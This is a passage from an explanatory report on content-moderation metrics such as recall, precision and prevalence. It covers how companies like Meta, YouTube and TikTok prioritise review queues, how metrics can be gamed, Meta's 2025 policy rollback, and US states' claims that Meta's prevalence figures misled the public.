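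The 60% is much higher than the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues found for removals with a median delay of about a day, partly because the simulation's average delay of one day includes many quick removals. Each post has the same chance of removal in every time step, so about a fifth of illegal posts are removed within six hours. The daily observations on Facebook could hardly detect removals that fast. The simulated filter also finds every illegal post eventually, which no real filter does.

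To estimate real delays, Truong and colleagues fitted a curve to the time between posting and removal in the EU's public database of moderation decisions for 2024. The estimated average delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These figures cover only items that the platforms labelled as illegal, so they don't describe ordinary moderation, where more than 99% of removals are for breaking the platforms' own rules. About nine in ten of the YouTube cases were copyright violations. For hate speech on YouTube, the estimated delay was 12 days.

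The same platforms mostly report that they respond to a notice within a day. Both claims can be true, because the platforms count from when someone flags the item. Most of the delay probably comes before anyone notices the item, so deadlines that start with a notice can do little to shorten it.

### Published measures between items and views

Some companies publish counts of removed items that also partly reflect how many people saw them. YouTube groups removed videos by how many views they had before removal. The shares below come from the March 2025 online edition of Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, which covers 9.5 million removed videos.

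| Views before removal | Share of removed videos |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.9% |
| 1–10 | 25.3% |
| 11–100 | 9.5% |
| 101–1,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2.6% |
| More than 10,000 | 1.3% |

Counting each removed video at the lowest number of views in its band gives a minimum total of about 1.5 billion views, four-fifths of them in the top band. The true total could be far higher, because the top band has no upper limit. The bands also leave out another 54 million videos that YouTube removed by closing their channels.

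According to YouTube, the share of removed videos that were taken down before any views fell from 74.8% in the last quarter of 2017 to 64.7% in the last quarter of 2019. The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* reports that by the third quarter of 2025 it was 38% of about 12.1 million removed videos.

YouTube's violative view rate fell sharply between late 2017 and early 2020, so the steady decline in the share of videos removed before any views may not mean that the filter got worse. A better filter could produce both trends. If it starts to catch videos that earlier versions missed, and catches some of them after a few views, the share removed before any views falls. Prevalence falls too, because those videos stop collecting views.

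Pinterest's transparency reports have grouped removed items into bands by reach, the number of different people who saw an item before removal. Someone who sees the same image five times adds five views but only one to its reach. Reach is therefore closer to the number of people affected, while views are closer to how often they were affected.

TikTok reported that 92.9% of the videos it removed in Kenya from April to June 2025 came down before anyone viewed them, according to Pulse Kenya's *TikTok removes over 500,000 videos in Kenya for guideline violations* (2025). Worldwide, it removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos posted in the second quarter of 2026, and 92.7% of those removed came down within 24 hours, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The other 7.3%, almost 14 million videos, stayed up for more than a day. If they include most of the popular removed videos,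 the 92.7% is a poor measure of what people saw.

All these measures describe only the items a company removed. The next table shows several measures for the two filters and for the slow version of filter B, which removes nine viral posts after 80,000 views each.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter B, slow on viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | 94.6% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Share of removals that came before any views | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
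| Share of removed posts' eventual views prevented | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| View-weighted recall | 54.1% | 87.3% | 21.8% |
| Remaining prevalence | 0.05% | 0.014% | 0.086% |

Removing viral posts slowly barely lowers the share of removals that happen before anyone sees the post, because 600 of the 609 removed posts are small. A company could truthfully report that share as 98.5% even though violating posts got nearly 80% of the views they would have had without a filter.

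The third row is Edelson and colleagues' "prevented dissemination" measure, with views in place of engagement. It exposes the slow removals, but it can't distinguish filter A from filter B because it leaves out the posts that each filter missed. View-weighted recall includes both misses and delays, but to calculate it, a company has to find the missed posts and predict how many views every removed post would otherwise have had. Prevalence doesn't require this prediction because it counts only views that happened.

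## What each metric rewards: viral content and the long tail

Filters A and B were fixed, with one better on posts that few people see and the other better on viral posts. A real company changes its filter over time, partly by choosing which posts its reviewers check, and that choice depends on which metric the company is trying to improve.

### Which post to review first

Suppose reviewers have time to check only some of the posts in a queue. Each post has a probability *p* of violating the policy and would get *v* more views on average if it stayed up. For simplicity, assume reviewers make no mistakes and spend the same time on every post.

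Reviewing a post removes *p* violating posts on average and prevents *p* × *v* violating views. Each post adds to these totals separately, so the company does best by reviewing the posts that add the most:

- To remove as many violating posts as possible, review those with the highest *p*.
- To lower prevalence as much as possible, review those with the highest *p* × *v*.

If some posts take longer to review, the company should divide each figure by the review time.

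Suppose one post is 90% likely to violate policy and will get 50 more views, while another is 5% likely to and will get 20,000 more. Reviewing the first prevents 45 violating views on average, and reviewing the second prevents 1,000. A company with a per-item target would still review the first, while one with a prevalence target would review the second, even if that post would get only 901 more views.

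The next table shows what 100 reviews achieve if the queue holds plenty of both kinds of post.

| | Posts with the highest *p* | Posts with the highest *p* × *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 90 | 5 |
| Permitted posts checked | 10 | 95 |
| Violating views prevented | 4,500 | 100,000 |

Under the prevalence target, reviewers spend 95% of their time on permitted posts, so they have more chances to remove one by mistake. If they wrongly remove 2% of the permitted posts they check, 99.8% of their removals are correct in the left column and about 72% in the right. Each wrongful removal in the right column also takes down a post that 20,000 people were about to see.

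### How companies order their queues

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn has ranked its queue by the probability of a violation alone, while Meta has multiplied that probability by views in the most recent period. Meta researchers have also considered using predicted future views, as in the derivation above.

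LinkedIn also uses a per-item target for its automatic decisions. Social Media Today reports that the company picks the model with the highest recall at extremely high precision, and that this model decides about 10% of queued items without a reviewer.

Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or only mildly objectionable, according to Meta (2024). Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give the formula behind the company's newer ranking by severity, virality and likelihood of violating. It scores each post by what Meta calls its integrity value:

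integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity is zero for permitted posts, so a post's predicted severity also reflects how likely the post is to be violating. The constant is meant to protect people from severe violations that few will see. Suppose a death threat has a predicted severity of 100 and is expected to get 20 more views, while a nude image has a severity of 1 and is expected to get 20,000 more. Without the constant, the threat scores 2,000 and the image 20,000. With a constant of 500, the threat scores 52,000 and the image 20,500, so the threat ranks first.

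Meta's stated objective is therefore a compromise between counting posts and counting views. But Avadhanula and colleagues also write that the queue ranks posts by how fast their integrity value is changing. Taken literally, this would remove the constant from the ranking, and they don't explain how it keeps its effect.

A new way of combining the scores of Meta's many classifiers raised total integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%) in an August 2021 test covering more than two million reviews. The test included markets as different as North America and Burmese speakers, but the published result is a single total, so it doesn't show whether the smaller markets gained.

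### When it pays to wait

Ranking by expected views has a weakness even when the only goal is to reduce violating views. Gocmen and colleagues illustrate it with an example, given here in thousands of views. Each hour, one text post and one video, equally likely to be violating, join the queue, and a reviewer can check one post an hour. A text post gets 2,000 views an hour for five hours. A video gets 3,000 in its first hour. After that, half of the videos get no more views, and the other half get 6,000 an hour for four more hours.

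The new video has more current views and more expected future views than the text post, so both of Meta's rules always send the video to the reviewer. The text posts go unchecked and get 10,000 views each. Meta would do better to leave each video up for an hour, review it only if it goes viral, and otherwise review the new text post. Unreviewed posts would then get an average of 8,000 views for each hour's arrivals instead of 10,000.

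Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a practical rule by capping the prediction of future views, so that a small chance of enormous popularity can't dominate the ranking. They tested the rule in a simulation that used the view histories of about 14,000 YouTube videos and randomly assigned probabilities of violation. It left at least 3.6% fewer violating views than the view-based rules, which did better than ranking by probability alone. It matched the view-based rules with 11–20% fewer reviewer hours. Savings on a real service could differ because the probability of a violation may depend on the kind of post that goes viral.

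### What a prevalence target can neglect

A threat in a comment thread may have four views, one of them by its target. It would take 5,000 such threats to add as much to prevalence as one violating post with 20,000 views. Posts in a closed group of 30 people also get few views, and members who agree with a post are unlikely to report it. A company that cared only about prevalence would have little reason to spend time on either the threats or the group posts.

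Minimising global prevalence can also leave small languages without reviewers. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 posts an hour. In a widely spoken language with a good classifier, 10% of the top-ranked posts are violating and each would get 1,000 more views, so an hour of review prevents 6,000 violating views. In a small language with a weak classifier, 2% are violating and each would get 100 more views, so an hour prevents 120. A company with that goal would hire no one for the small language until an extra hour in the large one prevented fewer than 120 violating views, even if a larger share of views in the small language were violating.

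Better ranking can't fix this, because reviewers can check only posts they understand. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook divides posts into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. Ranking sets the order within a queue, but how long the whole queue waits depends on staffing. In one of the paper's simulated examples, moving a queue to a different group of reviewers raised the share of reviewer time in use from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22. *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022) treats staffing as a separate problem and examines how to share spare capacity fairly among categories of harm, given each review team's languages and training.

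The long tail also depends more on automation. Facebook told reporters that it expected to automate more decisions about less severe violations, especially those that weren't spreading widely, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*. That makes sense when reviewers are scarce, but it leaves little-seen posts in small languages to the classifiers most likely to misclassify them.

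Audience size also affects who is protected from wrongful removal. According to CYRILLA, Meta runs an additional review to catch these mistakes when it has the capacity, and it prioritizes posts partly by predicted reach. Users with few followers may therefore wait longer for a correction than users with large audiences.

### Evidence from eight languages

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested whether Twitter gave priority to widely seen posts. They collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, and native speakers of eight languages labelled a sample of 540,000. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. Hateful tweets with more engagement were no more likely to disappear than the rest, and in one analysis they were less likely.

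Twitter therefore doesn't seem to have been following a prevalence target for hate speech, or at least not successfully. The study also didn't find that removal rates differed between languages, although hateful tweets are so rare that it could have detected only large differences.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderation by ranking tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, then giving each language the number of moderators that Twitter had reported. Moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with reported numbers. English, French and German speakers were noticeably better protected, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers got almost no protection. It took about 1,000 moderators to prevent most of the engagement in German, and at least ten times as many for a similar result in Arabic.

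Twitter had too few moderators in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, given how many tweets there were and how well the classifiers worked. These are among the most widely spoken languages in the world, so a small audience can't explain these results. The simulation assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the true shortage of moderators may have been smaller.

The study also estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together. This suggests that the gaps reflect a budget decision more than a technical limit.

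### Prevalence by country and language

One reply to these objections is that a company can measure prevalence separately for each country and language. If it sets a target for each one, a reviewer who prevents 120 violating views an hour in a small language may be worth hiring, because those views are a noticeable share of that language's total.

The main obstacle used to be cost. A random sample needs about 96,000 labels per language, so covering 50 languages would take 4.8 million. Risk-based sampling and language-model labelling have greatly reduced the cost.

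Accuracy is harder to guarantee. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed especially badly in non-European languages. They also tested GPT-5.1, which could find most hateful tweets only by producing many false positives. Newer models may do better, but a company needs expert labels in each language to find out. If its labeller and its filter are weak in the same languages, its prevalence figure will be least reliable in those languages, where users need it most.

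Public reporting doesn't fill the gap. The language breakdowns that Trujillo and colleagues found incomplete on most large platforms cover per-item accuracy, not prevalence.

A breakdown by language also does not help the target of a threat that four people see, because the threat still counts as only four views in any language.

### Improving the number without improving safety

Neglect is a side effect of trying to reduce violating views, but a company can also improve its figures without reducing those views. The table below starts with a service that has 10 million views, including 10,000 views of violating posts, so prevalence is 0.10%. Its filter has caught 600 of 1,000 violating posts and wrongly removed 106 permitted ones, so recall is 60% and precision is 85%.

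| What happens | Effect on the metric | Effect on what users see |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay adds 2.5 million harmless views | Prevalence falls to 0.08% | Just as many violating views |
| The company repeals a rule that 3,000 of the violating views fell under | Prevalence falls to 0.07% | None |
| Spammers upload 9,000 copies of a known image, and the filter blocks them all | Recall rises to 96% | None |
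| Reviewers remove 100 old violating posts that no one looks at any more | Recall rises to 70% | Almost none |
| The company raises its threshold, and the filter removes only 450 violating posts and 50 permitted ones | Precision rises to 90% | 150 more violating posts and 56 more permitted ones |

A company can make any of these changes honestly. People may enjoy autoplay, and the company may have good reasons to repeal a rule or remove fewer permitted posts. The changes are a problem only if someone takes the better number as evidence of a safer service.

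Per-item targets make the easy removals in the third and fourth rows attractive. Removing a post that will get no more views does not reduce prevalence, but it raises recall as much as removing one that is about to go viral. Such a post is also easier to classify, since reviewers can take their time and may already have seen several copies.

### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any metric that becomes a target.

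People usually see less harmful content when prevalence is lower, as long as policies, feed design and labelling stay the same or change for unrelated reasons. If executives judge teams by prevalence, those teams have a reason to favour whichever policy or design lowers the figure, and lower prevalence becomes weaker evidence of less harm. Goodhart's law doesn't make every target harmful, though. A reviewer who removes a violating post before it goes viral lowers prevalence by preventing people from seeing the post.

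The same problem can arise inside the review queue. If predictions of future views contain random errors, the posts at the top of the ranking will tend to be ones whose views the model has overestimated. Capping the predictions limits the overestimates. In Gocmen and colleagues' simulation, uncapped predictions for new videos had a typical error about 4.5 times that of capped ones.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what happens when employees have several tasks but their employer can measure only some of them. Employees divide their time so that the last hour spent on each task is worth the same to them. If the employer raises the reward for a measured task, they move hours to it from the others. This can happen even if they care about the unmeasured tasks, as long as all the tasks compete for the same time. When an unmeasured task is important enough, the employer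 may do best to offer no bonus for the measured one.

Reviewers' hours fit this condition well, because an hour spent on viral videos is an hour not spent on threats in private groups. If a manager's bonus depends on global prevalence, the manager has a reason to move reviewers from the threats to the videos, and a bigger bonus strengthens that reason. A bonus for precision would encourage the manager to leave borderline posts up.

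Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests separating the people who do hard-to-measure tasks from those who do easily measured ones. A company could judge one team by prevalence and have a second team, with its own staff and no bonus tied to views, handle threats and small languages.

Applying this to real companies is partly guesswork. Avadhanula and colleagues call integrity value Meta's top-line metric for content moderation, so there is probably some pressure to raise it. But managers' pay may not depend on it, and Meta's formula already gives weight to severe posts with few views.

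### Meta's change of course in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content. It ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules worldwide. It would keep searching proactively for illegal and severe violations but rely more on user reports for less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that 10–20% of those removals may have been mistakes.

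Meta turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and had cut them by more than 75% by August. These percentages measure the number of mistakes, which falls when a company removes less of everything. If a company goes from 1,000 removals with 200 mistakes to 500 with 50, it makes 75% fewer mistakes, but its error rate only halves, from 20% to 10%.

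Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* puts Meta's total removals at about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion the quarter before. Engadget reported that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million, which would account for almost half of the drop. Facebook removed only 3.4 million items for hateful conduct, the fewest since 2018. Because spam is so much more common than hate speech, the total shows very little about how Meta treated hate speech.

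Meta also found a smaller share of violations before users reported them. Social Media Today reported that automated detection fell by 12% for bullying and harassment and by 7% for hateful conduct. It pointed out that mistakes could have fallen partly because Meta was enforcing less overall. Fewer people appealed and Meta restored fewer posts, but one would expect both if its decisions had become either more accurate or just less frequent.

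Prevalence changed little at first. In the first quarter, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of violating posts in March, and the rise in violent content partly to an increase in such posts and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

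The second quarter gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because Meta attributed that quarter's rise in violent content on Facebook entirely to its changes to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to limit the increase, including improving its enforcement guidance. The prevalence of violent content fell by about 0.04 percentage points in the fourth quarter, after Meta adjusted its proactive detection, which also suggests that enforcement choices affect prevalence.

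Meta's own reports show that removing less content led people to see more violent content on Facebook, at least for a time. They don't show how much of the increase this caused, because labelling and world events also changed.

We can only infer whether harassment with small audiences increased. In the last row of the table above, the higher threshold leaves 150 more violating posts up. If each gets six views, that adds 900 violating views out of 10 million, or 0.009 percentage points. Meta publishes most of its figures as ranges 0.01 points wide, so an increase of that size might not show. Relying on user reports could produce this kind of increase, because posts with few viewers get few reports. The target of an attack can still report it after seeing it, but the company must then agree that it broke a rule.

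The narrower policy makes comparisons even harder. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Meta now allows people to argue for excluding others from certain jobs because of their gender or sexual orientation, and it dropped a ban on comparing people to filth because of a protected characteristic. Such posts no longer count toward prevalence, however many people see them.

### The survey that disagreed

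In June 2025, three campaign groups published a survey of 7,032 Facebook, Instagram and Threads users in 86 countries. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports that 72% of respondents said harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January. Two-thirds had seen harmful content since then, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. Meta declined to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta Platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* (2025).

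The survey can't show how common these experiences were among Meta's users. The groups recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, and Sherman and colleagues say the results don't generalise to all users. According to GLAAD, one of the three groups, the average respondent was about 50, and most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Many had probably heard about the new policy from the organisation that sent them the survey. They also had to judge five months of change from memory, because no one had asked them the same questions before January.

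Still, these people could be right about their own feeds even if Meta's figures are accurate. Suppose a group of users accounts for 2% of all views, and the prevalence of hateful posts in their feeds doubles from 0.10% to 0.20%. If nothing changes for anyone else, global prevalence rises from 0.100% to 0.102%, which still rounds to 0.10%. Respondents may also have counted posts that Meta had stopped treating as violations.

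Meta could test both explanations. It could relabel a sample of views from before January under the new rules and a sample from afterwards under the old rules, which would separate the effect of the policy from changes in what people saw. It could also publish prevalence by country and language and, where users agree to share the information, for the groups the survey was meant to reach. The survey's sponsors have asked Meta to hire an independent third party to analyse how the policy changes affected harmful content.

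## Whether either metric measures harm

The campaign groups surveyed people about what they remembered seeing, while Meta estimated how many views went to posts that broke its rules. Neither number directly measures harm, which is usually what people who consult them want to know about.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a number measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where test scores stand in for things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test itself. By that standard, prevalence could be a valid measure of how often people see violating content without being a valid measure of how much a service hurts them.

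Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this idea to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). One of their examples is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. The costs were accurate, but they understated the needs of people who had struggled to get treatment.

In 2025, Wallach and other researchers applied the same approach to generative AI, asking evaluators to spell out each step from a broad concept to an explicit definition, a measuring procedure and a number. For prevalence, the concept is harm, the definition is "content that breaks the written policy", the procedure is labelling a sample of views, and the number is a percentage. More labels and better labellers improve the procedure and the number, but they can't correct the definition if the policy leaves out harmful content or prohibits harmless content.

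A common way to check a metric is to compare it with another measure of the same thing. If the two disagree, at least one is measuring something else. Pinterest, for example, found only a weak correlation between prevalence and user reports, but the reports could be the inaccurate measure, since most people who see a bad post never report it.

### Three tests for a measure of harmful content

Resnick, Wu and Park (2023), in *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, set out three tests:

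- **Validity:** does the metric measure what it is supposed to, and can people use it to compare platforms, countries and periods?
- **Reliability:** does repeating the measurement give a similar result?
- **Robustness to strategic actors:** can a platform improve its score without changing what users experience?

Resnick and colleagues at the University of Michigan assessed discoverability, a metric from TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content from outside the platforms. TrustLab's contractors search each platform for sensitive topics, and discoverability is the share of the top five results that a rater judges harmful. TrustLab paid for the assessment but could demand only the removal of confidential information.

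Discoverability and prevalence have nearly opposite weaknesses. TrustLab can't see the platforms' search logs, so its searches may not be the ones real users make, and a new account may get different results from an old one. To measure prevalence, a company samples from what real users viewed. But the company writes the policy that determines which views count as violations, so it can lower its prevalence by repealing a rule. A platform can't lower its TrustLab score this way, because TrustLab applies its own definitions to every platform.

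A platform could still cheat TrustLab by recognising the contractors' accounts and showing them less harmful content. Resnick and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which switched on their emission controls only during tests. They suggest adding some new searches on the same topics each time the test is run. If the repeated searches return much less harmful content than the new ones, the platform may be treating the repeated ones differently.

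The report also describes a remedy for changes in what a metric covers. Suppose an average of 10% of search results are harmful across nine topics, and TrustLab adds a tenth topic where the figure is 20%. The plain average rises to 11%, although nothing has changed for users. The same problem arises in the Dow Jones share index whenever one company replaces another, and it is corrected by adjusting the number the total is divided by. The ten topics' scores add up to 1.1, so dividing by 11 instead of 10 keeps the index at 10%. After that, the index moves only when scores within topics change.

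When a policy changes, a platform could adjust prevalence in a similar way by relabelling a sample of views under both the old and the new rules. Meta could do this for its 2025 changes.

Validity also depends on whether harmfulness is a yes-or-no fact. Suppose that in a set of 100 posts, 70% of trained raters would call each of the first 50 harmful, and 10% would call each of the other 50 harmful. With one rater per post, about 40 posts get a "harmful" label. If the first 50 posts are harmful and the other 50 are not, the true prevalence is 50%, and the 40% estimate needs correcting for rater error. If a post's harmfulness is the share of raters who would call it harmful, 40% is already correct.

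Companies that report prevalence treat a violation as a yes-or-no fact, which makes sense for a written rule. Harm seems closer to a matter of degree, so it matters who rates it. An adult reviewer may see nothing wrong with a comment that a 14-year-old who knows the people involved would recognise as cruel.

### What has to be true for prevalence to measure harm

The argument that lower prevalence means less harm needs four premises:

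1. Content does harm only when someone sees it.
2. Every view of a violating item does the same amount of harm.
3. The written policy covers all harmful content and nothing else.
4. Harm adds up, so 100 views do 100 times as much harm as one, whoever the viewers are.

If all four were true, total harm would equal the number of violating views multiplied by a constant, and prevalence would measure harm per view exactly. None is exactly true, so how well prevalence measures harm depends on how far each one is from the truth.

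Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case of content that does harm even when nobody views it. Someone abused a child to make them, and the survivor has to live with knowing that copies exist. Each new viewing is a further violation, so views still matter. But a service that stores 10,000 copies has a prevalence of zero in any quarter when nobody opens one.

A defender of prevalence can reply that nobody should use it for images of child sexual abuse. Companies already try to block every known copy before anyone sees it, and Meta publishes no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation. This is a good reply, but it means that prevalence can't be the only measure of a service's safety.

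Prevalence counts every view equally, even though some views do much more harm than others. A death threat read only by its target adds one view, and so does a nude photograph that someone scrolls past without caring. A fraudulent investment advert may have no effect on 9,999 viewers but cost another their savings. If 10,000 people watch a video that humiliates a schoolgirl, nearly all the harm is to her rather than to the viewers, though a bigger audience makes the humiliation worse.

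Prevalence can still track changes in harm over time if the average harm per violating view stays about the same, even though some views are more harmful than others. If the mix of threats, nudity and fraud is stable, halving prevalence roughly halves the harm. But the average will change if a company concentrates on mild violations with large audiences, as a prevalence target encourages it to do.

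Prevalence measures views of content that breaks the company's policy, so it misses harm that the policy permits. A stream of videos praising extreme thinness may break no rule and still make a teenager with an eating disorder worse. Prevalence excludes those views but includes views of a harmless advert that the policy forbids. The company could ask its reviewers to label harm instead of violations, but they would disagree more often, and the published figure would include content that the company has no rule against.

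Prevalence is the same whether one person sees 100 posts encouraging self-harm or 100 people each see one, but the total harm may differ. The table below is based on the assumption that the harm to one person from *n* views is *n* raised to a power *b*, with the harm from a single view counted as 1.

| How harm grows with repeated views | One person sees 100 posts | 100 people see one post each |
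|---|---|---|
| More and more slowly (*b* = 0.5) | 10 | 100 |
| In proportion (*b* = 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Faster and faster (*b* = 2) | 10,000 | 100 |

Only the middle row matches how prevalence is calculated. The right value of *b* probably differs between harms. Someone who has already seen one gory image may be less shocked by the tenth, while a vulnerable person may be able to cope with one post about suicide but not a feed full of them. If harm grows faster than the number of views, prevalence greatly understates the damage done by a recommendation system that keeps showing self-harm posts to the same few teenagers.

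### Severity weights and separate figures

A company can account for unequal harm by multiplying each violating view by a severity weight, much as Meta's formula for ordering its review queue does, but the weights are hard to choose. Suppose a service has 9,000 views of forbidden nudity and 50 views of threats. One proposed change to the filter would halve the nudity views, preventing 4,500, and another would halve the threat views, preventing 25. The second change is better only if one view of a threat is worse than 180 views of nudity.

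Many people would probably say that seeing some kinds of harmful content is worse than seeing others, at least when the viewer is the target. But the company has to choose how much weight to give each kind, and that choice determines which team gets the credit. Publishing the weights would at least let outsiders recalculate the total with their own.

Reporting a separate figure for each kind of harm avoids having to decide how to weight different harms against each other, and Meta already reports prevalence by policy. Resnick and colleagues discuss the same choice for search topics. However, each category then needs a large enough sample of its own, and no single figure shows whether the service as a whole is getting safer. For the rarest and most severe violations, the sample may support only an upper limit on prevalence.

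Neither remedy deals with repeated exposure, because both count views without tracking who saw what. A company could draw a random sample of users, label everything each of them saw in a week, and publish the share who saw at least one violating item and the share who saw more than ten. A sample of 1,000 users with 1,000 views each would require a million labels. This would have been far too expensive with human reviewers, but Pinterest's language-model system can label more than a million items in a day.

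### Where counting items works better

Per-item accuracy suits wrongful removals better than missed violations. A filter that takes down a permitted post wrongs its author, however many people would have seen it. A person with few followers has as much right to an accurate decision as a celebrity, so wrongful removals should count equally, as they do in precision and the false positive rate.

Precision is an imperfect measure of the harm from wrongful removals. Readers are harmed as well as authors, and they lose more when the post is an eyewitness report from a war than when it is a holiday photo. Mistakes can also accumulate on the same people. If a filter wrongly removes one post from each of 1,000 authors, each has a small grievance. If it wrongly removes 1,000 posts from 20 people who write in one dialect, it may have silenced them, though its precision is the same. Reporting mistakes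 by language and by number per author would show the difference.

Weighting every item equally is harder to defend for violating content that the filter misses. Item recall is better than prevalence at capturing the harm of a threat that only one person reads, because it counts the missed threat in full. But it gives the same weight to a missed piece of spam that nobody opens.

Recall isn't a good measure for abuse images either. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 copies of an image, its recall is 99%, but the person shown in it is still harmed by the copy that remains. The number of known images with at least one copy still on the service would be closer to what matters to that person.

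### From a share of views to a share of users

A tiny share of views can affect a large share of users because people see so many items. If each view has a probability *p* of being violating, and views are independent of one another, the chance that someone sees at least one violating item in *n* views is:

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a person who views 1,000 items a week has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one violating item in a week, and about an 86% chance over four weeks. The table gives the weekly chance for lighter and heavier users.

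| Prevalence | 100 views a week | 1,000 views a week | 5,000 views a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.10% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

In practice, violating views are concentrated among some users, because recommendation systems show people more of what they have watched before and some people belong to groups where violating posts are common. Suppose everyone has 1,000 views a week at a prevalence of 0.05%, but 1% of users get 90% of the violating views. Each of those users sees an average of 45 violating items a week. The other 99% see one every 20 weeks on average, so about 5% of them see any in a given week. In total, about 6% of users see at least one that week, compared with 39% if each view were equally likely to be violating, independent of the user and their other views.

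Prevalence and the average number of views limit the share of users who can see a violating item, but they don't determine it. If users each view 1,000 items a week and prevalence is 0.05%, they see an average of half a violating item a week, so at most 50% of them can see one that week. The actual share could be almost anything up to that limit.

### The states' claim that low prevalence figures misled the public

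In 2023, US states began arguing in court that Meta's prevalence figures misled the public. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* contrasts Meta's report that 0.05–0.06% of Instagram views were of content that broke its bullying and harassment rules with an internal Meta survey from roughly the same time. In the survey, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the previous seven days, and 8.1% said they had been its target. Among users aged 13 to 15, 10.8% said they had been a target and 13.0% said they had received unwanted advances.

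These numbers are consistent. If exposure is independent and everyone has the same number of views, 28.3% of users will see at least one violating item in a week at about 600 views each, or 86 a day. That is plausible for a regular Instagram user. If violating views are concentrated among a few people, it would take many more views per user to reach 28.3%.

Tennessee explains the gap differently. According to its complaint, bullying is "rampant" on Instagram, but most of it doesn't violate Meta's rules. If that is right, prevalence is low because the policy leaves out most of what users would call bullying. Both explanations could be partly true. The survey also covers experiences that the prevalence figure was not meant to include, such as an unwanted advance in a private message.

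A correct prevalence figure can still mislead. A parent who reads that 0.05% of views are of bullying may conclude that a child is very unlikely to see any, when the chance of seeing some in a given week could be more than one in three. The complaint describes the figure as 5 or 6 in 10,000 "pieces of content", although Meta's figure counts views. Meta has also been imprecise, describing prevalence in its 2022 document about its internal controls as an estimate of "the amount of violating content".

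The complaint also quotes testimony from Meta's former director of engineering, who had warned Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the difference between prevalence and users' experiences. He testified that he believed Zuckerberg and other leaders had focused on prevalence because it gave a distorted picture of safety. This is one person's view of other people's motives. The gap he warned about is better established, because the numbers for both prevalence and users' experiences came from Meta.

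A separate complaint on behalf of 33 states makes a similar comparison for hate speech. As Social Media Today reported, Meta said that hate speech made up only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, while an internal survey found that 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

This comparison is weaker than Tennessee's. The figure of 10 or 11 views per 10,000 matches the first one Facebook published for hate speech, which covered only Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. If it came from there, it should be compared with the 17.6% for Facebook users, not the 19.3% for Instagram. Facebook's figure had fallen to 2 or 3 views per 10,000 by the last quarter of 2021, so the comparison depends heavily on the date of the survey. The survey question was also broader, because it included discrimination.

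Even taken at face value, the two Facebook numbers are compatible. At 10.5 violating views per 10,000, and with the same simple assumptions as before, 17.6% of users will have seen hate speech after about 185 views each. That is 26 views a day if the survey asked about the past week, and about six a day if it asked about the past month.

Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026) reports that Meta strongly disagreed with the states' allegations and said the evidence would show its "longstanding commitment to supporting young people". Meta's best defence of prevalence is that its reports define the metric as a share of views, and that EY found the published figures fairly stated under the reports' definitions. But EY was checking the calculations and did not assess what parents would take the figures to mean.

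### What the courts decided

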